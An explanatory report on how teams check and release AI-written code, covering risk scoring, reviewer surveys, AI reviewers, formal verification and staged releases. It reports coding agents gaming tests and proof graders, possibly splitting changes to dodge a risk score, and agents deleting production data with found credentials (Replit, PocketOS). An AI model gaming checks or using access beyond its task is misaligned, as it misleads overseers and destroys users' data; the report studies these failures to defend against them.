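| By score, which recognises 10 | $28,000 | $84,600 |
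| By score, which recognises 5 | $16,000 | $96,600 |
| By score, which recognises 3 | $11,200 | $101,400 |
| At random | $11,260 | $101,340 |

The second row, in which the 20% of changes that people read account for about half of the expected loss, is probably the realistic one. Meta's models caught 42% of incidents by holding back 10% of changes, and 61% by holding back 27%. In the fourth row, following the score is slightly worse than choosing at random. That could happen if the company's most dangerous changes were one-line edits to infrastructure and its score treated short edits as safe. Nobody would read those edits, whereas people would read a fifth of them if changes were chosen at random.

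### How reviewers sort AI-written requests

Few teams have enough recorded incidents to train a model, so their reviewers decide for themselves what deserves attention. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people in 31 countries how they do this when AI wrote the code. The researchers emailed developers from established open-source projects, including projects known to receive pull requests from AI agents, and advertised on LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

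Respondents rated how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation, first if a person had written the change and then if AI had. All the changes had passed their automated tests. For minor cleanup, 86% were likely to accept a person's change and 74% an AI's. For security-sensitive code the figures were 8% and 5%, so the kind of change mattered far more than the author. The gap was widest, at 52% against 20%, for refactoring, which restructures code and is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged, though passing tests are weak evidence that it has. Because everyone answered about human authors first and the AI question put more stress on explanation, Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

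Respondents talked less about danger when they described how they decide whether to start a review. Two thirds want an AI-written request to pass its tests first, and 57% want a clear description. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague, AI-generated description (65%), followed by a very large request that nobody had split up and missing tests (51% each). These signs mostly indicate how much work a review will take. A reviewer who sorts requests this way may read a tidy, harmless one first and put off a dangerous one, which is safe only if nobody merges the dangerous one before it is reviewed.

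Respondents generally thought it fair to treat a request more strictly if its author had left the explaining and testing to the reviewer. They were less inclined to penalise AI use itself. One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". If they suspected a newcomer of submitting AI output and moving on, 56% would first ask for proof that the newcomer understood the change, while 13% would close requests that looked like unedited AI output.

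When asked what team rule they would change, a third of the 171 people who gave usable answers wanted evidence suited to the type of change. One would require AI-written database changes to include the table's size and rollback instructions. Another 15% proposed sending risky changes to a specialist or another responsible person. The respondents were volunteers stating preferences, and they may behave differently when they have a full review queue, but their answers suggest that many reviewers would accept rules based on risk.

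### Small changes and split changes

The most obvious objection to sorting by risk is that a tiny change can cause an enormous failure. Data from Prime Video support this. Kurup and colleagues rated their models on a scale where 1 means catching every harmful change with no false alarms. A model that used only the amount of change, such as lines added and files touched, scored 0.57, while one that used only the structure and complexity of the code scored 0.81. Dropping the size measures from the full model made almost no difference. Mockus and colleagues did find the number of files useful at Meta, but a team that sends only long changes to a reviewer is still using a poor measure of risk. Supporters of this view can reply that the risk score should depend on what a change could reach or destroy, with firm rules for the worst cases.

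Any measure of risk will rate some dangerous changes as safe. In Meta's 2023 test, even with the better model, about 35 of the 305 incidents came from the half of changes it rated safer. RADAR now opens that half to trusted runbooks, although it uses a newer score and other checks. Supporters reply that hurried reviewers miss faults too, and that a staged release can limit the damage from faults that get through. A team can also reserve a few reviews for randomly chosen low-risk changes, to find out which dangerous changes its score misses. In the invented company, moving four of the 40 reviews from medium-risk to low-risk changes would add only about $390 to the expected weekly loss.

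Authors may also learn to tailor their changes to the risk score. Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 15,794 of Meta's riskiest changes. Half received an extra reviewer and a warning that authors could override by giving a reason. In that half, reviewers left 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from publication to merging rose by less than half a percent.

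Paraspatki and colleagues explain that authors often rework a change so that it scores below the threshold for an extra reviewer. Some of this rework is what Meta wants, such as simpler code or a way to switch the change off. But the trial measured scores and review activity, not incidents, so it can't show how many changes became safer and how many only scored better.

The simplest way to lower a score that counts files or lines is to split the change. An author can turn one change to twelve files into four changes to three files each, but the danger remains, or grows if the pieces work only together. A coding agent could do this with little effort. If it is told to get the work merged and can see the score, it can keep resubmitting until a version passes.

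A team can respond by scoring all the changes from one task together. Daily limits, like those in RADAR, also restrict how much any one source can slip through. The team can't simply treat small requests as suspicious, because reviewers have good reasons to ask for them.

Some of the signals used to predict risk also become less reliable when AI writes the changes. Meta's logistic regression used the number of changes an author had already made as a measure of experience. Meta's runbook agent merges about 3,000 changes a week, so by that measure it would soon appear to be the most experienced engineer in the company. Kurup and colleagues argue that their measures avoid this problem because the measures come from the change itself, but they didn't test AI-written changes separately. One part of Meta has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the risk score effectively no longer filters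 their changes, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

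## The view that machines should check machine-written changes

Supporters of the third view think most teams will eventually work the way that part of Meta already does. They argue that a coding agent can write in ten minutes what takes a colleague an afternoon to read, so only another machine can check the work without delaying it. They want people to write and approve the *specification*, a statement of what the software must do, and automated checks to review the code.

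In *Nobody is going to read the code*, Loker (2026) predicted in May that within a year most developers wouldn't look at code at all. Loker thinks AI makes more mistakes than people do, of a kind that reviewers are bad at catching, because finding them means working through every unusual case in code that somebody else wrote. Loker therefore argues that developers should check whether a feature behaves as they asked and let software read the code. Loker works for CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, so the prediction also promotes the company's product.

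### Teams that ship code nobody reads

StrongDM, a security-software company, set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. The team has two rules, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). People may not write any of the code, and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In what the team calls a software factory, agents write code and rework it until it passes the team's checks. StrongDM's *Factory* says that people specify what they want and correct the system as a whole.

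The programmer Simon Willison saw working demonstrations when he visited the team in October 2025. The product managed users' permissions across connected services. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) calls security software the last thing one would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, says a team that spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has "room for improvement". Willison estimates that at about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price. McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so outsiders can't tell how well the rules work.

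Others are trying the same thing on a smaller scale. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) adopted "I will not read a line of this code" as a starting constraint to find out which tests, guardrails and monitoring would have to replace review. Martin admits that it isn't yet safe to stop reading.

Anthropic relies less completely on machine checking, and its practice is a form of the second view in which machines do more of the reading. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code that the Claude Code team reviews, and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental picture of the codebase. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. But the team still requires human approval for some changes, depending on their risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code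 Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* names security-sensitive code as one area where the company still wants a human expert.

### Tests the agent can't see

StrongDM first tried ordinary tests, but its agents soon cheated. McCarthy gives the example of code that returns "true" just to pass a narrow test that expects "true". In the online shop, if the only test expects a $50 order with a 10% discount to cost $45, an agent could write a checkout that charges everyone $45. The agent could also edit the test, which is in the same codebase.

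StrongDM's answer is the *scenario*, a description of something a user wants to do from beginning to end, which the team often stores outside the codebase. For the shop, the process might go like this:

1. Someone writes a scenario in plain language: a customer enters a discount code, reloads the page, adds a gift card and pays.
2. The agent writes the checkout without seeing the scenario.
3. Other agents play the customer and run through the scenario many times.
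4. A language model reads the record of each run and judges whether the customer would have been satisfied.
5. The team calculates *satisfaction*, the share of runs that probably satisfied the user. If 194 of 200 runs did, satisfaction is 97%.

Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is effective but expensive. The score can hide a serious fault, though. If all six failures involved gift cards, the checkout might be failing every customer who uses one. The scenarios also become less useful if the agent gets a detailed report after each failure, because over many attempts it can learn what they contain.

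StrongDM had agents build working copies of the outside services its product depends on, including Slack and Google Drive. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these "digital twins" and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services. The shop could similarly test its database resize by applying the change to a copy of the database filled with sample orders and counting the orders afterwards. But the test could miss a problem if the copy behaved differently from Google's real database. For example, if the copy allowed a disk to shrink and the real database didn't, the test would pass and the real change could still delete the orders.

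### Static analysis

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. A typical tool breaks the code into its grammatical parts, traces where each piece of data can go, and compares those routes with a list of known dangers. For example, if the text a customer types into the shop's search box goes straight into a database command, an attacker could type their own command there. This is called SQL injection. The tool flags any route from the search box to the database that doesn't make the text safe first.

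These tools are quick and give the same result every time, but they only find what their rules describe, and no general rule requires a discount to apply only once. Engineers at the monitoring company Datadog wanted to know how a change would affect connected systems. According to a customer story by OpenAI, rule-based tools often can't show this, so the engineers added OpenAI's Codex as a reviewer.

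Some newer tools combine the two methods. InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes one released by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It uses fixed rules to choose and group files and to decide which checks apply, then has an AI agent analyse the code.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can look for faults that nobody has written a rule for. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes a product in which several agents work in parallel, each reading the change and the surrounding code for a different class of problem. A further step checks their findings against what the code actually does, to remove false alarms. The system then drops duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity, and posts each one beside the line it concerns. According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a team's technical lead can use a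 file called REVIEW.md to specify what the reviewer should look for.

Anthropic runs its Code Review system on nearly all its own pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as wrong. In one case the system flagged a routine-looking one-line edit that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it.

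An AI review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At $20 each, reviewing all 200 of the invented company's weekly changes would cost $4,000. The company can expect to lose $112,600 a week without review, so the AI reviewer would pay for itself if it prevented 4% of that loss.

OpenAI also has an AI reviewer check every internal pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that it caught more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole codebase and run code, instead of seeing only the altered lines. They also chose to let it miss some faults so that engineers wouldn't tire of false alarms and ignore it. In their formula, a comment is worth posting if this sum is positive:

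P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a fault would cost $500 if it got through, checking a comment takes $50 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm costs another $100 in lost trust. If the reviewer is 30% sure of a fault, the expected gain from commenting is 0.3 × $500 − $50 − 0.7 × $100 = $30, so it should comment. At 20%, the expected gain is −$30, so it should stay silent, even though one in five such suspicions would be right.

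That setting makes sense when a person reads the comments. A team without human reviewers should make its reviewer much more sensitive, because another agent can investigate each suspicion with little effort. Trębacz and colleagues use a more sensitive setting in training, where automatic checks grade a model's code and false alarms matter less. If a team stops reading code but keeps a reviewer tuned for busy engineers, the reviewer will leave out some real problems and nobody will be reading the code to catch them.

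Neither laboratory presents its reviewer as a replacement for people. Anthropic's *Code Review* says the product's findings "don't approve or block your PR", and Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk".

### Proving a program correct

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the AI version "vericoding". A person writes the specification in a formal language, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who or what wrote it.

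*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Leo de Moura, the chief architect of the proof checker Lean, argues for relying on proof. An agent can tailor its code to any fixed set of tests, but not to a proof that covers every input. De Moura wants the checker to be independent of the company that supplies the AI and short enough, at a few thousand lines, for people to audit all of it.

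Suppose the shop lets customers hold credit and send it to one another. A specification for the transfer function might cover any two different accounts, with balances *a* (the payer's) and *b* (the recipient's), and any amount *x*:

- If *x* ≤ *a*, the payer's new balance is *a* − *x*, the recipient's is *b* + *x*, and no other balance changes.
- If *x* > *a*, no balance changes.

An agent writes a program to transfer an amount *x* from a payer with balance *a* to a recipient with balance *b*. If *x* ≤ *a*, the program subtracts *x* from the payer's balance and adds it to the recipient's; otherwise it does nothing. The proof shows that the program meets the specification in both cases. Since (*a* − *x*) + (*b* + *x*) = *a* + *b*, a transfer never creates or destroys money. And since a transfer happens only when *x* ≤ *a*, the payer's new balance can't fall below zero. The proof also rules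 out faults that a tester might not think to look for, such as losing a cent on transfers above $10,000.

But the specification doesn't say that *x* has to be positive. If Mallory has no credit and Alice has $500, Mallory can "send" Alice −$100. Because −100 is less than 0, the first rule applies, so Mallory's balance becomes 0 − (−100) = $100 and Alice's becomes 500 + (−100) = $400. Mallory has stolen $100, but the program has followed its specification and the proof is still valid. The specification also doesn't say who may order a transfer, or what should happen if a browser sends the same order twice.

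Trying to prove the code correct would have exposed a different mistake in the specification. If the specification had covered *any* two accounts, including the same account twice, sending $10 to oneself would have to make one balance both fall and rise by $10. No program can do that, so the agent would have failed to find a proof, and somebody would have had to ask why. De Moura rightly counts this as a major advantage of proof, but it works only for requirements that contradict each other or the code, and can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

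### How much verified software AI can write

Proving software correct used to take too much work for nearly all programs. CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Even so, some verified code is in commercial use. Lean (2026) lists a tool, backed by more than 12,000 lines of proof, that adds privacy-protecting noise to data in one of Amazon's cloud services.

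AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In an experiment that de Moura describes, Anthropic's Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. It then proved that compressing data and decompressing the result returns the original. According to AI Engineer (2026), the work took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof, and the theorem covers inputs smaller than one gigabyte, a limit that wasn't in the plain-language requirement. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it.

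*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this library by running it more than 105 million times on damaged and hostile files. The attempt found no memory faults in the library's own code, which is remarkable for a program of this kind. It did find that a malformed archive could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had written proofs for. It also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and that the proofs had assumed to work.

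AI now finds most of the proofs that researchers ask for on short programs. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised its work in response to a checker's error messages and completed 725 of 782 tasks in a standard set. Larger systems are harder because one proof can depend on dozens of others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects with several connected modules each, and 90 minutes per project. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then.

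Agents look for shortcuts in proofs as well as in tests. For 14% of the specifications that the best agent failed to prove, Ye and colleagues' grading system rejected the agent's attempt because it had tried to cheat. In five other cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. This was legitimate, since no specification had mentioned speed, but a shop might notice the slower code when it is busy.

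The word "verified" can also mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method for writing verified code on short programming problems. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those it accepted stated no condition that the result had to meet. The checker had mostly confirmed only that the programs were well formed and would finish running. The researchers' own system requires a specification, but 11% to 15% of its proved programs still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes.

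An old program can sometimes serve as the missing specification. De Moura suggests writing a slow version that is obviously correct, then having AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same answer. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) shows that agents can do this for existing programs, including by replacing the algorithm. The method suits changes that should not alter behaviour, such as the refactoring that respondents to Rahman and colleagues were reluctant to accept from AI. It would not have helped with the discount fix, because requiring the new checkout to match the old one would have preserved the fault.

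### Writing the specification first

In *specification-driven development*, a team describes what it wants in structured plain language before an agent starts work. This is a looser version of formal specification, which few companies will use for a checkout page. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that agents need enough specification for the correctness of their work to be checked. With GitHub's Spec Kit, a free tool, a team first records permanent rules for the project in a "constitution". For each feature, the team then describes the behaviour it wants, the tool turns the description into a technical plan and a list of small tasks, and an agent carries out the tasks.

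Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, concludes that discipline in writing specifications, not the ability of the AI model, is what limits the reliability of AI-assisted software. The paper mostly proposes this and doesn't measure it. Farrag reviewed 67 sources and used an economic theory of contracts to argue that teams should specify more tightly when code is specific to their business, when the AI's output is unpredictable, and when they use AI often. The only new data come from a pilot with 14 experienced engineers in three teams, who worked for two months as usual and then two months with Spec Kit:

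| Approximate range | As usual | With Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to deliver a feature | 8–12 working days | 6–9 working days |
| Rollbacks per month | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Changed lines reversed within two weeks | 12–18% | 6–10% |
| Time spent writing a specification | none | 45–90 minutes per medium feature |

The changes were all improvements, but no team continued without Spec Kit for comparison, and the AI models may have improved during the four months. Farrag acknowledges both problems and calls the pilot illustrative. To support the main conclusion, a study would have to vary the specifications and the models separately.

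### Objections and replies

If one model writes the code, the tests and the review, the same misunderstanding can go undetected in all three. Farrag calls this circular validation and cites a survey in which 10% of practitioners handed quality checks back to the AI that had written the code. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore watch for signs that the model is learning to write faults that its own reviews miss, by comparing its reviews of AI-written and human-written changes. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar.

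Supporters recommend hidden scenarios and reviewer models from a different company, though different models can share blind spots. They can also check the tests through *mutation testing*, in which a program makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and counts how many the tests detect. This exposes weak tests, but not a shared misunderstanding such as "one reduction per order". Only a scenario or specification from someone who knows the shop's policy will reveal that.

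Incomplete specifications are a harder problem, as Mallory's theft shows. Supporters can fairly reply that a human reviewer also works from an incomplete and usually unwritten idea of what the code should do. A correction to a specification also lasts. Once someone adds that *x* must be positive, every later version of the transfer function has to obey the rule, whereas a reviewer who spots the missing check this month may overlook it next month.

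That reply assumes that a person understands the specification well enough to correct it. In the zlib conversion, AI also translated the plain requirement into a formal one. A manager who approves forty pages of AI-written logic without following it is again approving unchecked work, and those pages now define what counts as correct. StrongDM's plain-language scenarios avoid some of this problem because far more people can read them, but a language model then has to judge whether the software satisfies them, with no guarantee that it judges correctly.

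The teams in these accounts also tend to have advantages that others lack. StrongDM's team started with no old code to protect. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, compares most teams to self-driving cars that share roads with human drivers. In such teams, people and agents work on the same old code, which seldom has a specification, and the knowledge of what it should do is mostly in colleagues' heads. If those colleagues stop reading changes, comprehension debt may grow until nobody can say whether a specification is right. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) adds the legal worry that StrongDM's rules upend how people assign responsibility for software.

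Proof is also hard to apply to infrastructure. To prove that the shop's database resize is safe, someone would need an exact specification of how Google's or Amazon's cloud responds to every command, and the provider can change that behaviour without asking the shop. Rehearsing the resize on a copy and forbidding database deletions are more practical, but they miss some faults, which the shop would then discover in production.

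## The view that safety comes from limiting and reversing damage

Supporters of the fourth view expect some faults to reach production no matter who or what checked the code, so they try to make each failure small and short. The view comes from *site reliability engineering*, a discipline that began at Google more than 20 years ago, in which software engineers keep large services running. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that a service should be reliable enough but no more, because engineers who are reducing risk aren't building features. Google's *Canarying Releases* argues that inspection is never enough, because a test environment is never identical to production and tests probably don't cover every situation. It concludes, "Some defects will reach production."

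In *AI in SRE*, Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues apply this view to AI-written changes. They describe engineering organisations that want to quadruple the number of changes they make. Like critics of the first view, they expect that mandatory line-by-line review at that volume would lead reviewers to approve changes without properly checking them. Charity Majors of Honeycomb, which sells software monitoring tools, similarly argues in *Production Is Where the Rigor Goes* that checking before release brings quickly diminishing returns, so teams have to keep testing in production. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, adds that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year, even where the underlying defect was in code. A reviewer might have seen nothing wrong with that code when it merged.

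### How long a staged release takes to reveal a fault

In a staged release, Google calls the small group that gets the new version the *canary* and everyone else the *control*. The operator should compare the two groups over the same period, because comparing Monday's new version with Sunday's old one would mostly measure the difference between the days. The operator also needs separate figures for each group. If the new version fails on 20% of its requests but gets only 5% of traffic, it adds 1% to the overall failure rate, which is easy to overlook.

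Smaller faults take longer to detect. Suppose the online shop has grown to a million requests an hour, of which 0.1% normally fail. The operator sends 1% of traffic, or 10,000 requests an hour, to a new version. About 10 of those requests will fail each hour if the version is harmless, and about 20 if it doubles the failure rate.

These counts vary by chance. A harmless version will have 15 or more failures in about 8% of hours, and the bad one will have 15 or fewer in about 16%. So the operator sets the alarm at a number of failures that a harmless version would reach no more than about 1% of the time. The chance of catching the bad version then depends on how long the stage lasts:

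| Length of stage | Failures expected, harmless version | Failures expected, bad version | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the bad version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 20 | 19 | 0.7% | 62% |
| 2 hours | 20 | 40 | 32 | 0.8% | 91% |
| 3 hours | 30 | 60 | 44 | 1.0% | 99% |

A reliable alarm therefore takes about three hours, during which the bad version causes about 30 extra failures. If the operator had released it to everyone at once, the same number of requests would have arrived in under two minutes. The small stage limits further failures while the operator reacts. If a rollback takes 20 minutes, a full release would cause more than 300 further failures in that time, while the 1% stage would cause about three.

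Now suppose a fault affects only one user in 100,000, and that users send about the same number of requests each. At the 1% stage it causes one extra failure every ten hours, during which about 100 requests would fail anyway. For a small increase like this, an alarm with a 1% chance of error either way takes roughly

hours needed = 21.6 × *b* / *d*²

where *b* is the normal number of failures per hour and *d* is the number the fault adds. With *b* = 10 and *d* = 0.1, that comes to 21,600 hours, or about two and a half years. Sending all traffic to the new version would cut the wait to nine days, but ordinary variation from one week to the next would easily hide a 1% rise in failures.

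Sorting failures by type makes a fault much easier to detect. If the fault produces a new error message, a single one is enough, and the operator has a 95% chance of seeing it within 30 hours. This assumes that each request is assigned independently, with a 1% chance of going to the new version. But many services keep each user on one version so that pages don't change between clicks. If the shop has a million users and picks 10,000 of them for the first stage, there is a 90% chance that the fault affects none of the 10,000, however long the stage lasts.

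Operators usually check the count before the three hours are up. Checking it every minute gives a harmless version many more chances to reach the alarm level by luck. *Sequential testing* adjusts the level to allow for repeated checks, and *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) cites a 2019 framework that uses it in staged releases.

These waits limit how many changes a team can release. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping ones can distort each other's results. A team running three-hour canaries day and night could complete 56 a week. With 200 changes a week, it would have to put three or four in each release. If agents raised the number to 2,000, each release would contain about 36, and an alarm would show only that something among them was wrong.

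Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting periods to become a bottleneck. They want "adaptive" releases, in which software assesses a new version's health at machine speed. Better measurements could help, but the software would still have to wait for customers to send requests. Beyond some point, a team that wants faster answers has to expose more users to the new version or accept less reliable alarms.

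### Automatic rollback and separate regions

AWS (2021) sent the US standards agency NIST an article by its engineer Clare Liguori about how Amazon releases changes with nobody watching. A new version goes first to one machine or to a small share of requests, usually no more than 10% of those in its area. Software monitors error rates, response times and machine load. If any crosses a limit, the software reinstalls the previous version, often before the engineer on call has started to investigate. A change can also break a neighbouring service, so an alarm in any of a team's services reverses every deployment the team has under way in the same region.

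Rollback works only if the old code can handle the data the new code wrote. Suppose the shop's new checkout records a discount as "10%" where the old one wrote "0.10". If the old version can't read "10%", rolling back will break every discounted order placed since the release. Amazon checks for this problem by running both versions side by side in a test environment. Its sample checklist for code reviewers also includes checking whether the change can be reversed without trouble.

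Cloud companies group their data centres into *regions* and divide each region into *zones*, so that a failure in one doesn't have to affect the others. Amazon therefore never releases a change to two zones of a region at the same time. A change goes first to one quiet region, zone by zone, and then to a busy region where customers are likely to use all the new code. After that it might go to three regions together, then to as many as twelve, and then to the rest. The release software waits at least an hour each time it puts the change on a first machine, 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

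Those days give slow faults time to appear, and a fault that shows up on the first day affects only a few customers. A shop that runs in one region with one order database gets much less protection.

### Feature switches

AI-written changes make rollback riskier because many more of them may merge before anyone notices a fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". If dozens of changes have gone live since the faulty one, restoring the old version also removes any security fixes among them.

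Their main remedy is a *feature switch*, which engineers usually call a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off while the program runs. The shop's checkout would contain both the old discount calculation and the new one, and the setting would determine which one each customer gets. The team could deploy the new code switched off, turn it on for 1% of customers, and turn it off again within seconds if the totals looked wrong, without undoing anything else released that week. GitHub's *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* (2021) says its engineers put any potentially risky change behind a switch, because rolling back code takes time and delays their colleagues' deployments.

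Turning on a switch can itself cause an outage, so Amazon releases new switch settings in stages too. Old switches are also a nuisance, because each one leaves two versions of some behaviour in the code. Ten switches that affect the same page allow 1,024 combinations, which is more than anyone will test. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) reports that Uber has used AI agents to remove more than 16,000 outdated switches, with the teams that own the code reviewing each removal.

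Papapanagiotou and colleagues also propose that AI write a patch during an outage, so that a team can fix the fault without returning to an older version. This is more doubtful, because the patch is another AI-written change, made in a hurry. Majors quotes software experts at a 2026 retreat who concluded the opposite, that changing code should be the last resort in an incident, after better rollback and better switches.

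### Error budgets

An *error budget* is the amount of failure a team agrees to tolerate before it halts new changes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets one for an imaginary game service. The service aims for 99.9% of requests to succeed and receives a million requests in four weeks, so 1,000 may fail. If more than 1,000 have failed in the past four weeks, the team stops all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. After any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate the cause and commit to fixing it.

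Staged release makes the budget last longer. The game receives about 1,490 requests an hour. A version that fails 20% of requests would use up the budget in under three and a half hours if it went to every player, but in about 67 hours if it received 5% of traffic.

The budget is attractive for AI-written changes because it responds to failures, no matter how many changes there are or who wrote them. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. If agents tripled the number of changes and each was as likely to fail as before, the budget would run out much sooner. The resulting halt would slow the agents down without anyone having to read their code.

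However, Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. Agents could build up that backlog much faster than people, so a team that freezes releases would probably also have to stop its agents from producing new features and have them work on reliability instead.

### Agents that act on live infrastructure

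Staged release gives little protection against an agent that can delete the only copy of something. Supporters of this view therefore try to limit which actions such agents can take and to make sure that somebody can undo them.

The main limit is on permissions. An agent preparing the shop's database resize can edit the settings file and open a pull request without a password for the live database. Hall (2026) argues in *AI code quality* that agents used for development shouldn't have production credentials at all. Hall's example is Replit, a coding platform whose agent deleted data from a user's application in 2025. Replit has since separated development databases from production ones by default. If an agent has to work in production, Papapanagiotou and colleagues would give it its own identity, with access only to what the task requires and only when it needs it. They also want limits on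 how fast it can act, so that a loop of mistaken commands stops early.

An access token that an agent finds by chance can defeat these precautions. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a startup, found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, a hosting provider. The agent used it to delete the company's production data. In Railway's report on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available but the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

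Deletion protection can delay a deletion instead of blocking it. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent had sent its command through a programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway (2026) announced that the interface now has the same 48-hour delay. Someone other than the agent should hold the permission to change such a setting.

Backups need the same separation. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as its live data, and a single command deleted both. Railway, which also keeps off-site copies, later recovered the database. The shop could keep its backups in a separate account where the agent can add copies but can't delete or overwrite them.

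Rehearsal shows whether these arrangements work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every tool that agents use to have a "dry run" mode, a preview much like Terraform's plan. Hall also recommends rehearsing the recovery before any change to stored data. When the shop tries its resize on a copy of the database, it could also delete the copy and time the restore from a backup. If restoring takes four hours and the shop makes a backup every hour, a failed resize could close the shop for four hours and lose up to an hour's orders. The owner can decide in advance whether that is acceptable, or have someone make an extra backup just before the resize.

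Google combines several of these limits in a system that sits between its agents and production. An agent can't run a command to divert traffic from a group of machines itself. It submits a request to the system, which rehearses the action, checks that it relates to an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems high, the system requests a person's approval. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses all the agents' ongoing actions.

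### Faults that the measurements miss

Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app, estimates that staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. That is a large benefit from one technique, but most incidents would still happen.

Alarms can miss silent errors in data. A checkout that charges $40 instead of $45 would set off none of the alarms in Liguori's examples. Supporters reply that the operator should measure outcomes more directly, such as by comparing the average discount per order in each version. But every additional measurement can raise false alarms, and Google suggests using perhaps a dozen measurements at most. If each of twelve independent measurements has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 11% of harmless releases will set off at least one.

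Google also gets evidence from Detectr, a system that gathers complaints from support tickets, forums and social media and uses AI to group those that seem to describe the same fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit it with reducing the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. Detectr depends on people noticing and reporting problems, and few customers will report that they paid $5 too little. By the time an accountant finds that error, months of backups may also contain it.

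Security holes are harder still to handle this way, because a hole causes no failures until an attacker uses it, and even then the attacker's requests succeed. Google notes that its calculations about canaries and error budgets don't cover incidents such as a data leak. Undoing the change closes the hole but can't recover the stolen data. Supporters of this view have no good answer to this within their own approach, so they have to rely on review and static analysis to find holes before release.

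Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email to every customer. Supporters would delay such actions where possible, as Railway did with deletions. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes a queue where an agent's changes and deletions wait until a person approves them. This is sensible for rare and dangerous actions, but it brings back the human check that this view was meant to make less important. When the queue is long, reviewers may also approve changes without properly checking them.

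Latent faults remain, such as the discount fix that fails only at the end of the month. A team can catch this fault by setting the clock forward in a test environment, but only if somebody has thought of that condition. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, from the company Mozilla.ai, suggests recording how people actually use a system and replaying that use in isolation. It offers this as an answer to the moral objection that if companies "ship fast and observe", their users suffer the consequences of the speed.

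Google's chapter describes a related method, in which the new version receives a copy of live traffic and the system discards the new version's responses, so users see none of its mistakes. But a copied order might charge a real credit card unless the team cuts the connection to the bank, which leaves that part of the checkout untested.

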